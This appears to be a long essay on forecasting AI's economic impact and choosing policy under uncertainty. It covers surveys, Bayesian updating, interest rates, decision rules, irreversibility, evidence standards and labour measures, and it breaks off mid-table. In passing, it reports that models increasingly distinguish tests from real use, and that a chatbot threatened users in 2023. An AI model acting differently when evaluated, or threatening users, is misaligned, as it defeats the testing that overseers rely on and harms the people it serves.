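Respondents may also have struggled to imagine the rapid scenario. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that things would "go bananas" if it did. If a specialist took two years to consider the question seriously, some respondents probably didn't do so in eight hours.

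### How much weight the survey deserves

Bayesian Investor thinks many of the forecasts are about ten times too low, partly because participants relied too heavily on historical growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, since the survey displayed historical data prominently. They also compared their results with those of a panel that answered in February 2026, which gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Either the panellists had good reasons to think the economy responds slowly to AI, or they too started from past growth and adjusted too little.

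The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 economists and AI experts (2.5 percent) took part. According to Bayesian Investor, a list of 2,209 people in the AI industry yielded only 30 participants, and those who saw AI changing their work the most may have been too busy to answer. The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, because people who care about AI are more likely to spend eight hours on the study. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for the unmeasured opinions of those who declined.

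In their analysis of variance, Karger and colleagues also capped growth in the combined distributions at 10 percent a year so that a few outliers would not dominate, although some experts forecast much faster growth. The cap is sensible for describing typical opinion, but it hides how far apart the most extreme forecasts are.

The survey also closed before the results of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, close to the slow scenario's standard for freelance software jobs four years later. However, the index includes other kinds of work, and the scenario also requires household robots. Economists who answered today would probably give the slow scenario less than 38.6 percent.

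The survey is good evidence of what economists who study growth and AI expect, and their forecasts for the next few years deserve considerable weight. Cautious forecasts of GDP have held up so far, though cautious forecasts of AI's abilities have failed. The survey is much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, because neither the economists nor their critics have data on one.

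### Updating on what has happened so far

Bayes' rule adjusts probabilities after new evidence by multiplying the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then scaling the results so they add up to 100 percent.

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability that AI will change the economy modestly by 2030, a 36 percent probability that it will do so substantially, and a 14 percent probability that it will do so extremely. The 14 percent matches the economists' probability of rapid progress in AI's *abilities*, but most of those economists would give extreme economic change a lower probability. This person then considers the evidence that AI has had no clearly visible effect on national productivity by late 2026.

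| | Starting probability | Chance of no visible effect by late 2026 | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 55% |
| Substantial | 36% | 0.85 | 0.306 | 35% |
| Extreme | 14% | 0.60 | 0.084 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.865, so the probability of the extreme case becomes 0.084/0.865, or about 10 percent. It falls so little because even an economy headed for extreme change would probably look ordinary in 2026. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues likewise barely differ before 2028. Anyone who treats unremarkable productivity statistics as proof that AI is hype is assuming that an extreme change would already be visible.

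The answer depends on the 0.60, which is a guess. The extreme case would fall to 5 percent at 0.30 and stay at 14 percent at 0.90. The starting probabilities matter even more. In a similar survey, Bayesian Investor gave 3, 48 and 49 percent to slow, moderate and rapid progress. Someone who started with those probabilities for economic change would still give the extreme case about 40 percent after the same evidence.

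It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If firms have barely begun to use AI, that alone would explain flat profits outside technology and small effects on employment, as well as the earlier observation. Treating all three as independent evidence against the extreme case, each with the same chances as in the table, would lower its probability to about 4 percent without good reason.

Later evidence could be much stronger. Of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, only the modest one implies growth below 3.5 percent in the year to the start of 2030. Suppose the chance of growth that low is 90 percent in the modest scenario, 15 percent in the substantial one and 2 percent in the extreme one. If growth then turned out to be below 3.5 percent, the probability of the extreme scenario would fall from 10 percent to less than half a percent.

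### What would separate the scenarios sooner

A government would prefer not to wait until 2030. The amount of work people do with AI should change noticeably before GDP does. The table starts from the mid-2026 figures that Korinek and colleagues use, and shows where AI use would stand at the end of 2027 if it moved in a straight line towards each scenario's 2030 values:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
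|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 17% | 21% | 29% |
| How often people use it for them | 10% | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.2% |

The real gaps at that date would probably be smaller, because change in the scenarios speeds up later. But a survey that found people using AI for 9 percent of their work at the end of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the modest scenario. A result near 2 percent would count against the extreme scenario, though it would not rule out rapid growth later.

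It would also help to know whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them, and how much it is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Either development would make the extreme scenario more likely, but both concern AI's abilities and wouldn't show that other firms were adopting it.

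Forecasters can say in advance how much such a result would change their minds. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how fast they would expect AI to progress, and how they would expect it to affect society, if certain hypothetical findings came true. Forecasters who have answered such questions beforehand will find it harder to explain away the real result. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) takes a similar approach, tracing the spread of growth forecasts to three assumptions and arguing that each leads to predictions people can already test.

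### What market prices can tell

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices may be a better guide than surveys. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should show whether investors expect transformative AI. Halperin also worked on the economists' survey.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief, if it were widespread, would push interest rates up. A standard formula for the real interest rate is

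*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *ρ* is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. With *ρ* at 1 percent, *θ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent. Chow and his co-authors found that countries' long-term real rates have indeed been higher when people expected faster growth. Rates in 2023 were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon.

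That is good evidence that most investors did not consider explosive growth likely, but much weaker evidence that they gave it no chance. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth over the next ten years and a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth. With the same *ρ* and *θ*, the ten-year interest rate would be only a little over half a percentage point higher than if 2 percent growth were certain. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that difference. So interest rates are a poor way to tell whether investors give the extreme case a 10 percent chance or almost none.

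Critics of the argument also doubt that bond prices reflect what the best-informed people think. An investor who expects transformative AI in 15 years can bet on higher interest rates, but may lose money for a decade before being proved right, and won't profit if AI kills everyone. A few such investors won't move a market as large as that for government bonds. The theory may also miss some reasons to save. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down even as expected growth rises.

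High interest rates would be ambiguous too, because a boom in building data centres raises demand for borrowed money whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. According to the theory, this means that investors came to see rapid growth or a catastrophe as less likely, which is an odd response to better AI.

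Share prices are a weaker guide to growth than interest rates are. In a simple model, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the dividend growth rate. If investors require 6 percent and dividends grow by 2 percent, the share is worth 25 times its dividend. If AI raises both figures by three percentage points, the share is still worth 25 times its dividend, although dividend growth has more than doubled.

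Share prices also depend on who keeps the profits. If competition forces AI companies to sell their services cheaply, AI could transform the economy while their shareholders earn little. A company can also become very valuable by selling a popular product in an economy growing at an ordinary rate. The recent rise in AI share prices therefore shows that investors expect large profits from AI, but not that they expect explosive economic growth.

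### Combining forecasts without losing the disagreement

Averaging usually helps when forecasters are estimating the same thing in roughly the same way, because some guess too high and others too low. It can mislead when they belong to opposing camps. Suppose 60 forecasters expect growth of 2.5 percent and 40 expect 15 percent. The average is 7.5 percent, which none of them expects. A finance ministry that budgeted for 7.5 percent would collect far too little tax if growth were 2.5 percent and be unprepared for the upheaval if it were 15 percent. The median is 2.5 percent, which doesn't reflect the second camp's view at all.

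It is better to keep both forecasts and decide how much weight each deserves. The number of people who support each forecast is a poor basis for that decision, because a survey's organisers choose whom to invite. The economists' survey would have produced different overall figures if it had included 69 people from AI companies and 27 economists.

Experts who rely on the same evidence should also count for less than their number suggests. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of *c*, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

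*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as about 1.9 independent forecasters, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2. Many economists in the survey drew on the same history of electricity and computers, and many AI forecasters follow the same measurements from METR. If AI spreads differently from computers, or METR's tests mismeasure AI's abilities, most of a group could be wrong in the same way. A forecaster who uses different evidence may add more information than another ten who use the same evidence.

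The way forecasts are combined also affects how uncertain the experts appear. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took separate medians of everyone's low, central and high estimates. They also pooled the forecasts by averaging each person's whole distribution, which preserves the disagreement. If AI progress is rapid, the pooled forecast gives about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of American adults will be in the labour force in 2050, a risk that the median forecast of 55 percent doesn't show.

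Karger and colleagues cite research suggesting that medians may be more accurate, and that pooling can produce badly calibrated ranges even when each forecaster is well calibrated. They also warn against planning only for the median outcome. So a treasury might reasonably use the median for its main budget forecast, but it should look at the pooled distribution before deciding how much unemployment its benefits system must be able to handle. In the illustrative update above, the modest case was the most likely, but there was still a 45 percent chance of something bigger.

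### When the probabilities are too disputed to use

Some disagreements remain after people have agreed on definitions and shared their evidence. In a report drafted largely by language models under researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a precaution that pays off only in the extreme case. If the precaution would then save $50 billion, it is worth buying when the probability of that case is above 2 percent. The two starting points in the update led to probabilities of about 10 percent and 40 percent, so both sides should support it. If it would save only $2 billion, the probability would have to exceed 50 percent, and both should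 reject it. If it would save $5 billion, the threshold is 20 percent, and the decision depends on whose probability the government accepts.

More information may settle such a case if the two sides differ over something measurable, such as how often firms use AI. It is less likely to help if they disagree about how an economy with very capable AI would work, since no such economy exists yet. Researchers use the term *deep uncertainty* when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. Picking a number between 10 and 40 percent would then look precise without resolving the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

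## Choosing a policy when the odds are disputed

A government that cannot determine the probabilities still has to choose, since waiting is also a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, but they can lead to different policies from the same figures, so picking a rule is partly a judgement about which mistakes are worst.

### The same losses under different rules

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait until AI's effects are obvious. It can prepare in stages, by hiring experts, collecting data and drafting larger measures that it will introduce only if warning signs appear. Or it can start a full programme now. The illustrative losses below combine the cost of each policy with the harm it fails to prevent.

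| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 12 | 45 |
| Full programme now | 40 | 25 | 20 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst loss is 100 for waiting, 45 for staged preparation and 40 for the full programme, so a government that follows this rule starts the full programme. The rule needs no probabilities, but this means it leads to the same choice whether the chance of extreme change is one in three or one in a million.

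Strong versions of the precautionary principle would restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. That rule gives little guidance when restricting the technology is also dangerous. Under the milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

Another rule uses regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that arrives. If change is extreme, the full programme is best, with a loss of 20. Waiting would lose 100, so its regret would be 80, while staged preparation would have a regret of 25. If change is modest, waiting is best, with no loss, and the full programme has a regret of 40. The largest regret is 80 for waiting, 40 for the full programme and 25 for staged preparation, so a government that wants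 the smallest maximum regret prepares in stages.

A government willing to use probabilities can calculate each policy's expected loss. With the probabilities from the illustrative update above (55 percent for modest change, 35 for substantial and 10 for extreme), staged preparation has an expected loss of about 11.5 (0.55 × 5 + 0.35 × 12 + 0.10 × 45). Someone who gives the three cases 90, 8 and 2 percent should wait instead.

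| | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss at 55, 35 and 10 percent | Expected loss at 90, 8 and 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 80 | 20.5 | **4.4** |
| Staged preparation | 45 | **25** | **11.5** | 6.4 |
| Full programme now | **40** | 40 | 32.8 | 38.4 |

Some people will still disagree with staged preparation. After the same update, the superforecaster Bayesian Investor's starting probabilities become about 4, 56 and 40 percent. The full programme then has an expected loss of 23.6, only 1.3 lower than the 24.9 for staged preparation. For someone whose probabilities are 55, 35 and 10 percent, the full programme's expected loss is more than 21 higher than that of staged preparation. Staged preparation is therefore a sensible compromise, since it is only slightly worse than the full programme by the first set of probabilities and much better by the second.

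### How an analyst can rig the answer

The worst-loss rule depends here on the difference between 40 and 45. An analyst who dislikes the full programme could raise its estimated cost under modest change from 40 to 46, which would give staged preparation the smallest worst loss, and few people could say which figure was right.

The expected loss depends heavily on the most extreme outcome, which is also the hardest to estimate. With probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, waiting is best if its loss under extreme change is 100. If that loss is 200, the expected loss of waiting rises from 4.4 to 6.4, and staged preparation becomes very slightly better.

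An analyst can also change the result by choosing which options to include. Suppose a report adds emergency controls that would lose 90 under modest change, 60 under substantial change and nothing under extreme change. No rule in the table would select them. But they lower the best achievable loss under extreme change from 20 to 0, which raises staged preparation's regret in that case from 25 to 45. The full programme's largest regret is still 40, which is now the smallest maximum of any option. Leaving out staged preparation would also put the full programme first, since its maximum regret is smaller than that of waiting.

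The way an analyst divides up the possible futures can also change which policy looks best. If the analyst gives modest, substantial and extreme change equal weight, staged preparation has the lowest expected loss. If the analyst splits extreme change into mass unemployment, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives each of the five cases equal weight, the full programme has the lowest expected loss. The split raises the total probability of extreme change from 33 to 60 percent, even though nothing about the world has changed.

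Bias can also arise without any intent to mislead. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from being unprepared would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from overpreparing is diffuse. Rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. People can also defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

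The estimate for staged preparation is also optimistic if the government is slow to move to the next stage. The approach is worth much less, for example, to a country whose legislature takes three years to pass an emergency bill. If the loss from staged preparation under extreme change were more than 60, its largest regret would exceed 40, and the full programme would be the better choice by that rule.

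### Searching for the assumptions that matter

One defence against rigged figures is to try many others. Researchers at RAND do this with a method they call robust decision making. They use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for the conditions that the bad outcomes have in common, revise the plan to cope with them and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, if at all, when they ask whether the remaining bad conditions are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

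In a 2010 paper, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND tested a southern California water agency's plan. The plan did badly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. When the plan let the agency monitor its supplies and invest more if shortages loomed, 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes disappeared. The agency didn't have to agree on a rainfall forecast first.

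The same approach works on the loss table. Instead of asking whose probabilities are right, an analyst can find the probabilities at which each option has the lowest expected loss:

- Staged preparation is best whenever modest change has a probability below 78 percent and extreme change has one below 34 percent.
- Waiting can be best only if modest change is more than 78 percent likely, and is certain to be best above 92 percent.
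- The full programme can be best only if extreme change is more than 34 percent likely, and is certain to be best above 58 percent.

If one official puts the chance of extreme change at 5 percent and another puts it at 30 percent, they can therefore stop arguing about that number, provided both think modest change is less than 78 percent likely. They should discuss the losses instead.

Robust decision making is limited because researchers can test a plan only in futures they have thought of, and their model may be wrong about how AI affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They concede that many such preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

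### What a government can undo

The loss table treats the choice as a single decision, but governments can learn and change course. How much that helps depends on what they can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it. They showed that waiting can be right even when the expected benefits of development exceed the expected costs, because a government can still develop preserved land after learning more but may be unable to restore a wilderness it has developed.

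A similar choice arises with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they offer large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but that developers cannot recall them after release.

Suppose such a model has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, in which case releasing it now is worth 100, and a 20 percent chance of causing damage of 300. The expected value of releasing it now is 20 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), so a cost-benefit analysis that ignored the option to wait would approve the release. But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. The expected value of waiting is then 72 (0.8 × 90), because the developer would release the model only if testing showed it was harmless.

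Delay is valuable when it prevents irreversible harm and people use the time to learn, so this result reverses if either condition fails. If the developer could limit the damage to 10 by withdrawing the model as soon as harm appeared, releasing it now would be worth 78, more than waiting. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only lose a year of benefits.

Irreversibility is a reason for caution about restrictions as well as about technology, because policies can also be hard to reverse. A new agency acquires staff and supporters, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it as a barrier to newcomers. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that regulators later approve.

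Waiting for information has another drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has grown around it and changing it is slow and expensive. Nobody planning the first roads for cars could foresee suburbs that depend on driving, and a city that wants fewer cars now has to rebuild itself. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply. For example, a school that tries an AI tutor in two year groups can drop it if pupils learn less, but only if the school has kept its teachers.

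### How fast should a risky technology spread?

Acemoglu, who expects only small productivity gains from AI over ten years, has also studied how society should adopt a technology that might be much more powerful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In the model, a disaster becomes less likely the longer society goes without one.

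If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains by using the new technology (*n*) instead of the old one (*o*). The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The terms in square brackets are the value today of the output the sector would lose by being stuck with the new technology, plus the damage that technology would do. They depend on the damage relative to the sector's output (*δ*), the growth rates of the two technologies (*g*) and the rate at which society discounts the future (*ρ*).

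In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent initial probability that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and society discounts the future by 4 percent a year. Even in the least dangerous sector, where damage would equal output, the expected damage from a year's use is initially a quarter of the old technology's annual output (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25). If nothing else changed, even this sector should adopt the new technology only if it produced at least 25 percent more than the old one.

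That hurdle falls the longer no disaster occurs. After 20 years without one, the probability that one is still coming is about 8 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the formula implies that the least dangerous sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the most dangerous, where damage would be five times output, after about 43.

The faster a new technology grows, the longer society should keep it out of the sectors where it could do most harm. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it earlier, after about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. A faster-growing technology would do more damage in the wrong hands, and its expected gains in the distant future are so large that a few more years of delay matter relatively little.

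Firms would adopt the technology too soon because they would bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A uniform tax could slow adoption but not change which sectors adopt first. If setting separate taxes is impractical, a government could let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of high-risk ones until it has a safer record.

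The decades in this example depend on assumptions the two economists chose for illustration. They reached the 20 percent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume that damage rises in proportion to the technology's abilities. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt the technology sooner. Their model also leaves out foreign rivals that might adopt it first. They advise caution in interpreting their conclusions and write that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

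The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, a government that adopts AI everywhere learns for certain whether it is harmful, while one that adopts it in a tenth of cases has a one-in-ten chance of noticing any harm.

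Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3. There is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). The government then knows whether AI is harmful and continues only if it is not, which adds an expected gain of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6 × 1). The expected total is a gain of 0.34, so the government should adopt AI quickly to learn whether it is harmful, even though it expects AI to do more harm than good.

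If the government can't reverse adoption, then with the same numbers it should not adopt AI at all. At a 30 percent chance of harm, it should start with about 60 percent of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. So Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that governments should be cautious when harm is irreversible. They disagree about how much anyone can learn by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest that trying AI in a few sectors first might help.

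Both assumptions fit some of AI's risks. Before a model is released, testers can ask it to break into a practice network. But laboratory tests can't show what ten years of AI tutoring does to children, or how employers will respond when AI can do half of a junior lawyer's work. Governments would learn very little about those effects from delay without trials.

Laboratory tests are also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This weakens the case for relying on tests alone, but it would still be unsafe to release a model to find out whether it can design pathogens.

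### How much evidence should a government demand?

Governments also disagree about how much they need to learn before they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report was written to inform governments' choices and recommends no particular policy.

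Some officials and researchers want strong evidence before governments act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in the same year that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before a government adopts a policy that commits it heavily.

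One approach is for regulators to assess marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what already exists. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison that any search engine would also find, banning the answer prevents little harm. If the chatbot corrects the mistakes that usually make amateurs fail, the added danger could be large. Without this comparison, a government might restrict a useful system without making the poison any harder to produce.

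In 2025 Bommasani and his co-authors developed the argument. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that policy should help produce evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. They also favoured measures that would reduce harm with or without AI, such as making software harder to attack.

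In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded to the 2024 article by warning that demanding evidence first can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies know the most about their systems but have reasons to keep quiet, so a regulator that waits for them to volunteer proof of harm may not get it for a long time. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that led to it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

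Casper and colleagues add that evidence is better for some risks than for others. Researchers can easily measure whether a chatbot insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect. There is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had a reassuring record of nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues recommend separating rules about what companies may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell, while a labeling requirement only makes it tell people what is in the food. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind of rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind, such as requiring companies to register their most powerful models or report serious incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

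This distinction resolves much of the dispute, since Bommasani and his co-authors also want governments to collect more information. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of such rules "practically negligible". Paperwork that is minor for a large company may be a serious burden for a five-person start-up. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is usually much lighter than a ban's, and that leading developers have already promised to do many of the things such rules require.

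Their historical examples are also one-sided. The warnings about tobacco and climate change were right, but other warnings have been exaggerated. In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating new diseases. They resumed the work under strict rules, which officials gradually relaxed as the expected harm did not appear. That case supports taking a warning seriously before there is proof, but also making the precautions easy to loosen.

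Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that its argument is wrong. A more general problem is that regulators depend on information from outsiders. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in public comments to American agencies, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. Agencies with their own experts are less vulnerable to this.

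The remaining dispute is over when to impose costly restrictions without proof. The standard of evidence should vary from case to case, because the probability that justifies a measure depends on its cost relative to the harm it would prevent, as with the $1 billion precaution discussed earlier. Officials should therefore demand strong evidence for expensive measures that they can't easily reverse, and accept weaker evidence for cheap ones that they can drop. They should scrutinize estimates of the harm just as closely, because anyone can lower the required probability by imagining a larger disaster.

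### Resilience or restricted access

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands or make society better able to withstand it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, favors the second approach, resilience, as the overall strategy for catastrophic risks. It also calls for governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

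"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that restrictions on access to AI will eventually fail because the knowledge needed to build it spreads. Meanwhile, the restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies, where one error or theft could affect everyone. The paper favours putting defences where attacks take place. An AI system that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can detect thousands of similar messages from a suspicious account. Better filters would also stop fraud by people who don't use AI.

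Resilience is therefore useful in many futures, including those in which the forecasts of AI's abilities are wrong. It is also needed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because safeguards on AI systems will probably fail sometimes and someone has to be ready to absorb the damage and recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth, until better measurements ruled it out. The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices, so no measurement will settle it soon. Even a low risk may deserve priority if the harm would be great enough.

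That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that restrictions would reduce the risk. The same blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, though for different reasons, and worries about slowing defensive technology while adversaries improve their attacks.

A stronger objection is that some harms spread faster than people can adapt. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines at record speed in 2020, but it still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome for a Western country to authorise a fully tested one. If AI helped someone release a worse virus, hospitals and vaccine factories would save many lives, but people would still die in the first months, before a vaccine was ready. Preventing the attack would be far better, and that might mean restricting both the AI and the laboratory supplies needed for it.

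Encryption is a current example. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of cryptography in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each said it had found weaknesses in encryption methods used online. The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

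Organisations had something to switch to because the US standards agency had published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, in response to a different threat. But replacing encryption in banks, hospitals and old equipment can take years. If attackers can exploit the weaknesses to read encrypted messages, they can also read any vulnerable messages they recorded earlier, and upgrading the encryption later won't protect those messages.

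Restricting access can allow time for such repairs. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities, and then released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of concerns about their use in cyberattacks.

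The time a restriction gains depends on how soon others build something similar. Downloadable Chinese models are only months behind, so restricting American companies alone might gain no more than half a year. That is long enough for a software company to repair a single fault, but not for a country to replace its encryption. For slow repairs, a government would need agreements with other countries, or would have to start before anyone found the weakness.

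Restrictions also hinder defenders, who may need the same model to find faults before attackers do. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this problem if they include the people who maintain widely used software and run essential services. If only large technology companies get early access, a regional hospital may learn about the danger at the same time as its attackers.

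## Sorting jobs, tax and spending policies by how far they rest on the forecast

A government that prepares in stages must still decide which measures to adopt now, which to keep ready and which to leave alone. One test is whether a measure would be worth its cost if AI changed the economy only modestly. Better unemployment benefits pass, because people lose jobs for many reasons besides AI. A permanent income for every adult fails if its only justification is mass unemployment. Other measures work like fire insurance, which a homeowner can sensibly buy without expecting a fire, as long as the premium is low.

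The table applies this test to eight measures. The costs are for the United States, and the set-up times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Time to set up | Evidence | If AI's effects are modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worth doing anyway** | | | | |
| Data on AI use and jobs | Small | Months | Danish studies show what good records allow | Useful for other policies |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Up to $67,500 for someone who earned $60,000 | One to two years | Replaces lost income; economists expect no effect on growth | Few extra claims |
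| Retraining with employers | About $2,500 per voucher today, far more for long courses | One to three years | Mixed, best for apprenticeships | Helps workers displaced by other causes |
| **Insurance** | | | | |
| Wage insurance | Up to $10,000 per worker | One to two years | Strong, but from a small programme | Few extra claims |
| Standby income support | Staff and software | One to two years | Payment problems in 2020 | Ready for an ordinary recession |
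| Plans for new taxes | Staff | Several years | Economic models | Unused drafts |
| **Bets on large effects** | | | | |
| Universal basic income | About $3.2 trillion a year | Several years | No trial on this scale | Enormous cost, smaller workforce |
| Public computing projects | About $120 billion a year in one proposal | Several years | Forecasts | Chips that lose value unused |

### What economists and the public prefer

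Karger and colleagues asked their survey participants about six policies. The retraining proposal would give displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for two years. The unemployment insurance would pay people displaced by automation 75 percent of their old salary for up to 18 months. The basic income would give every adult $1,000 a month, and the job guarantee would offer anyone a federal job at $15 an hour or more.

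The last two columns show the median economist's forecast of each policy's effect in 2030, in percentage points. Ranges cover forecasts with and without rapid AI progress.

| | Economists in favour | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public | Effect on yearly growth | Effect on workforce participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 |
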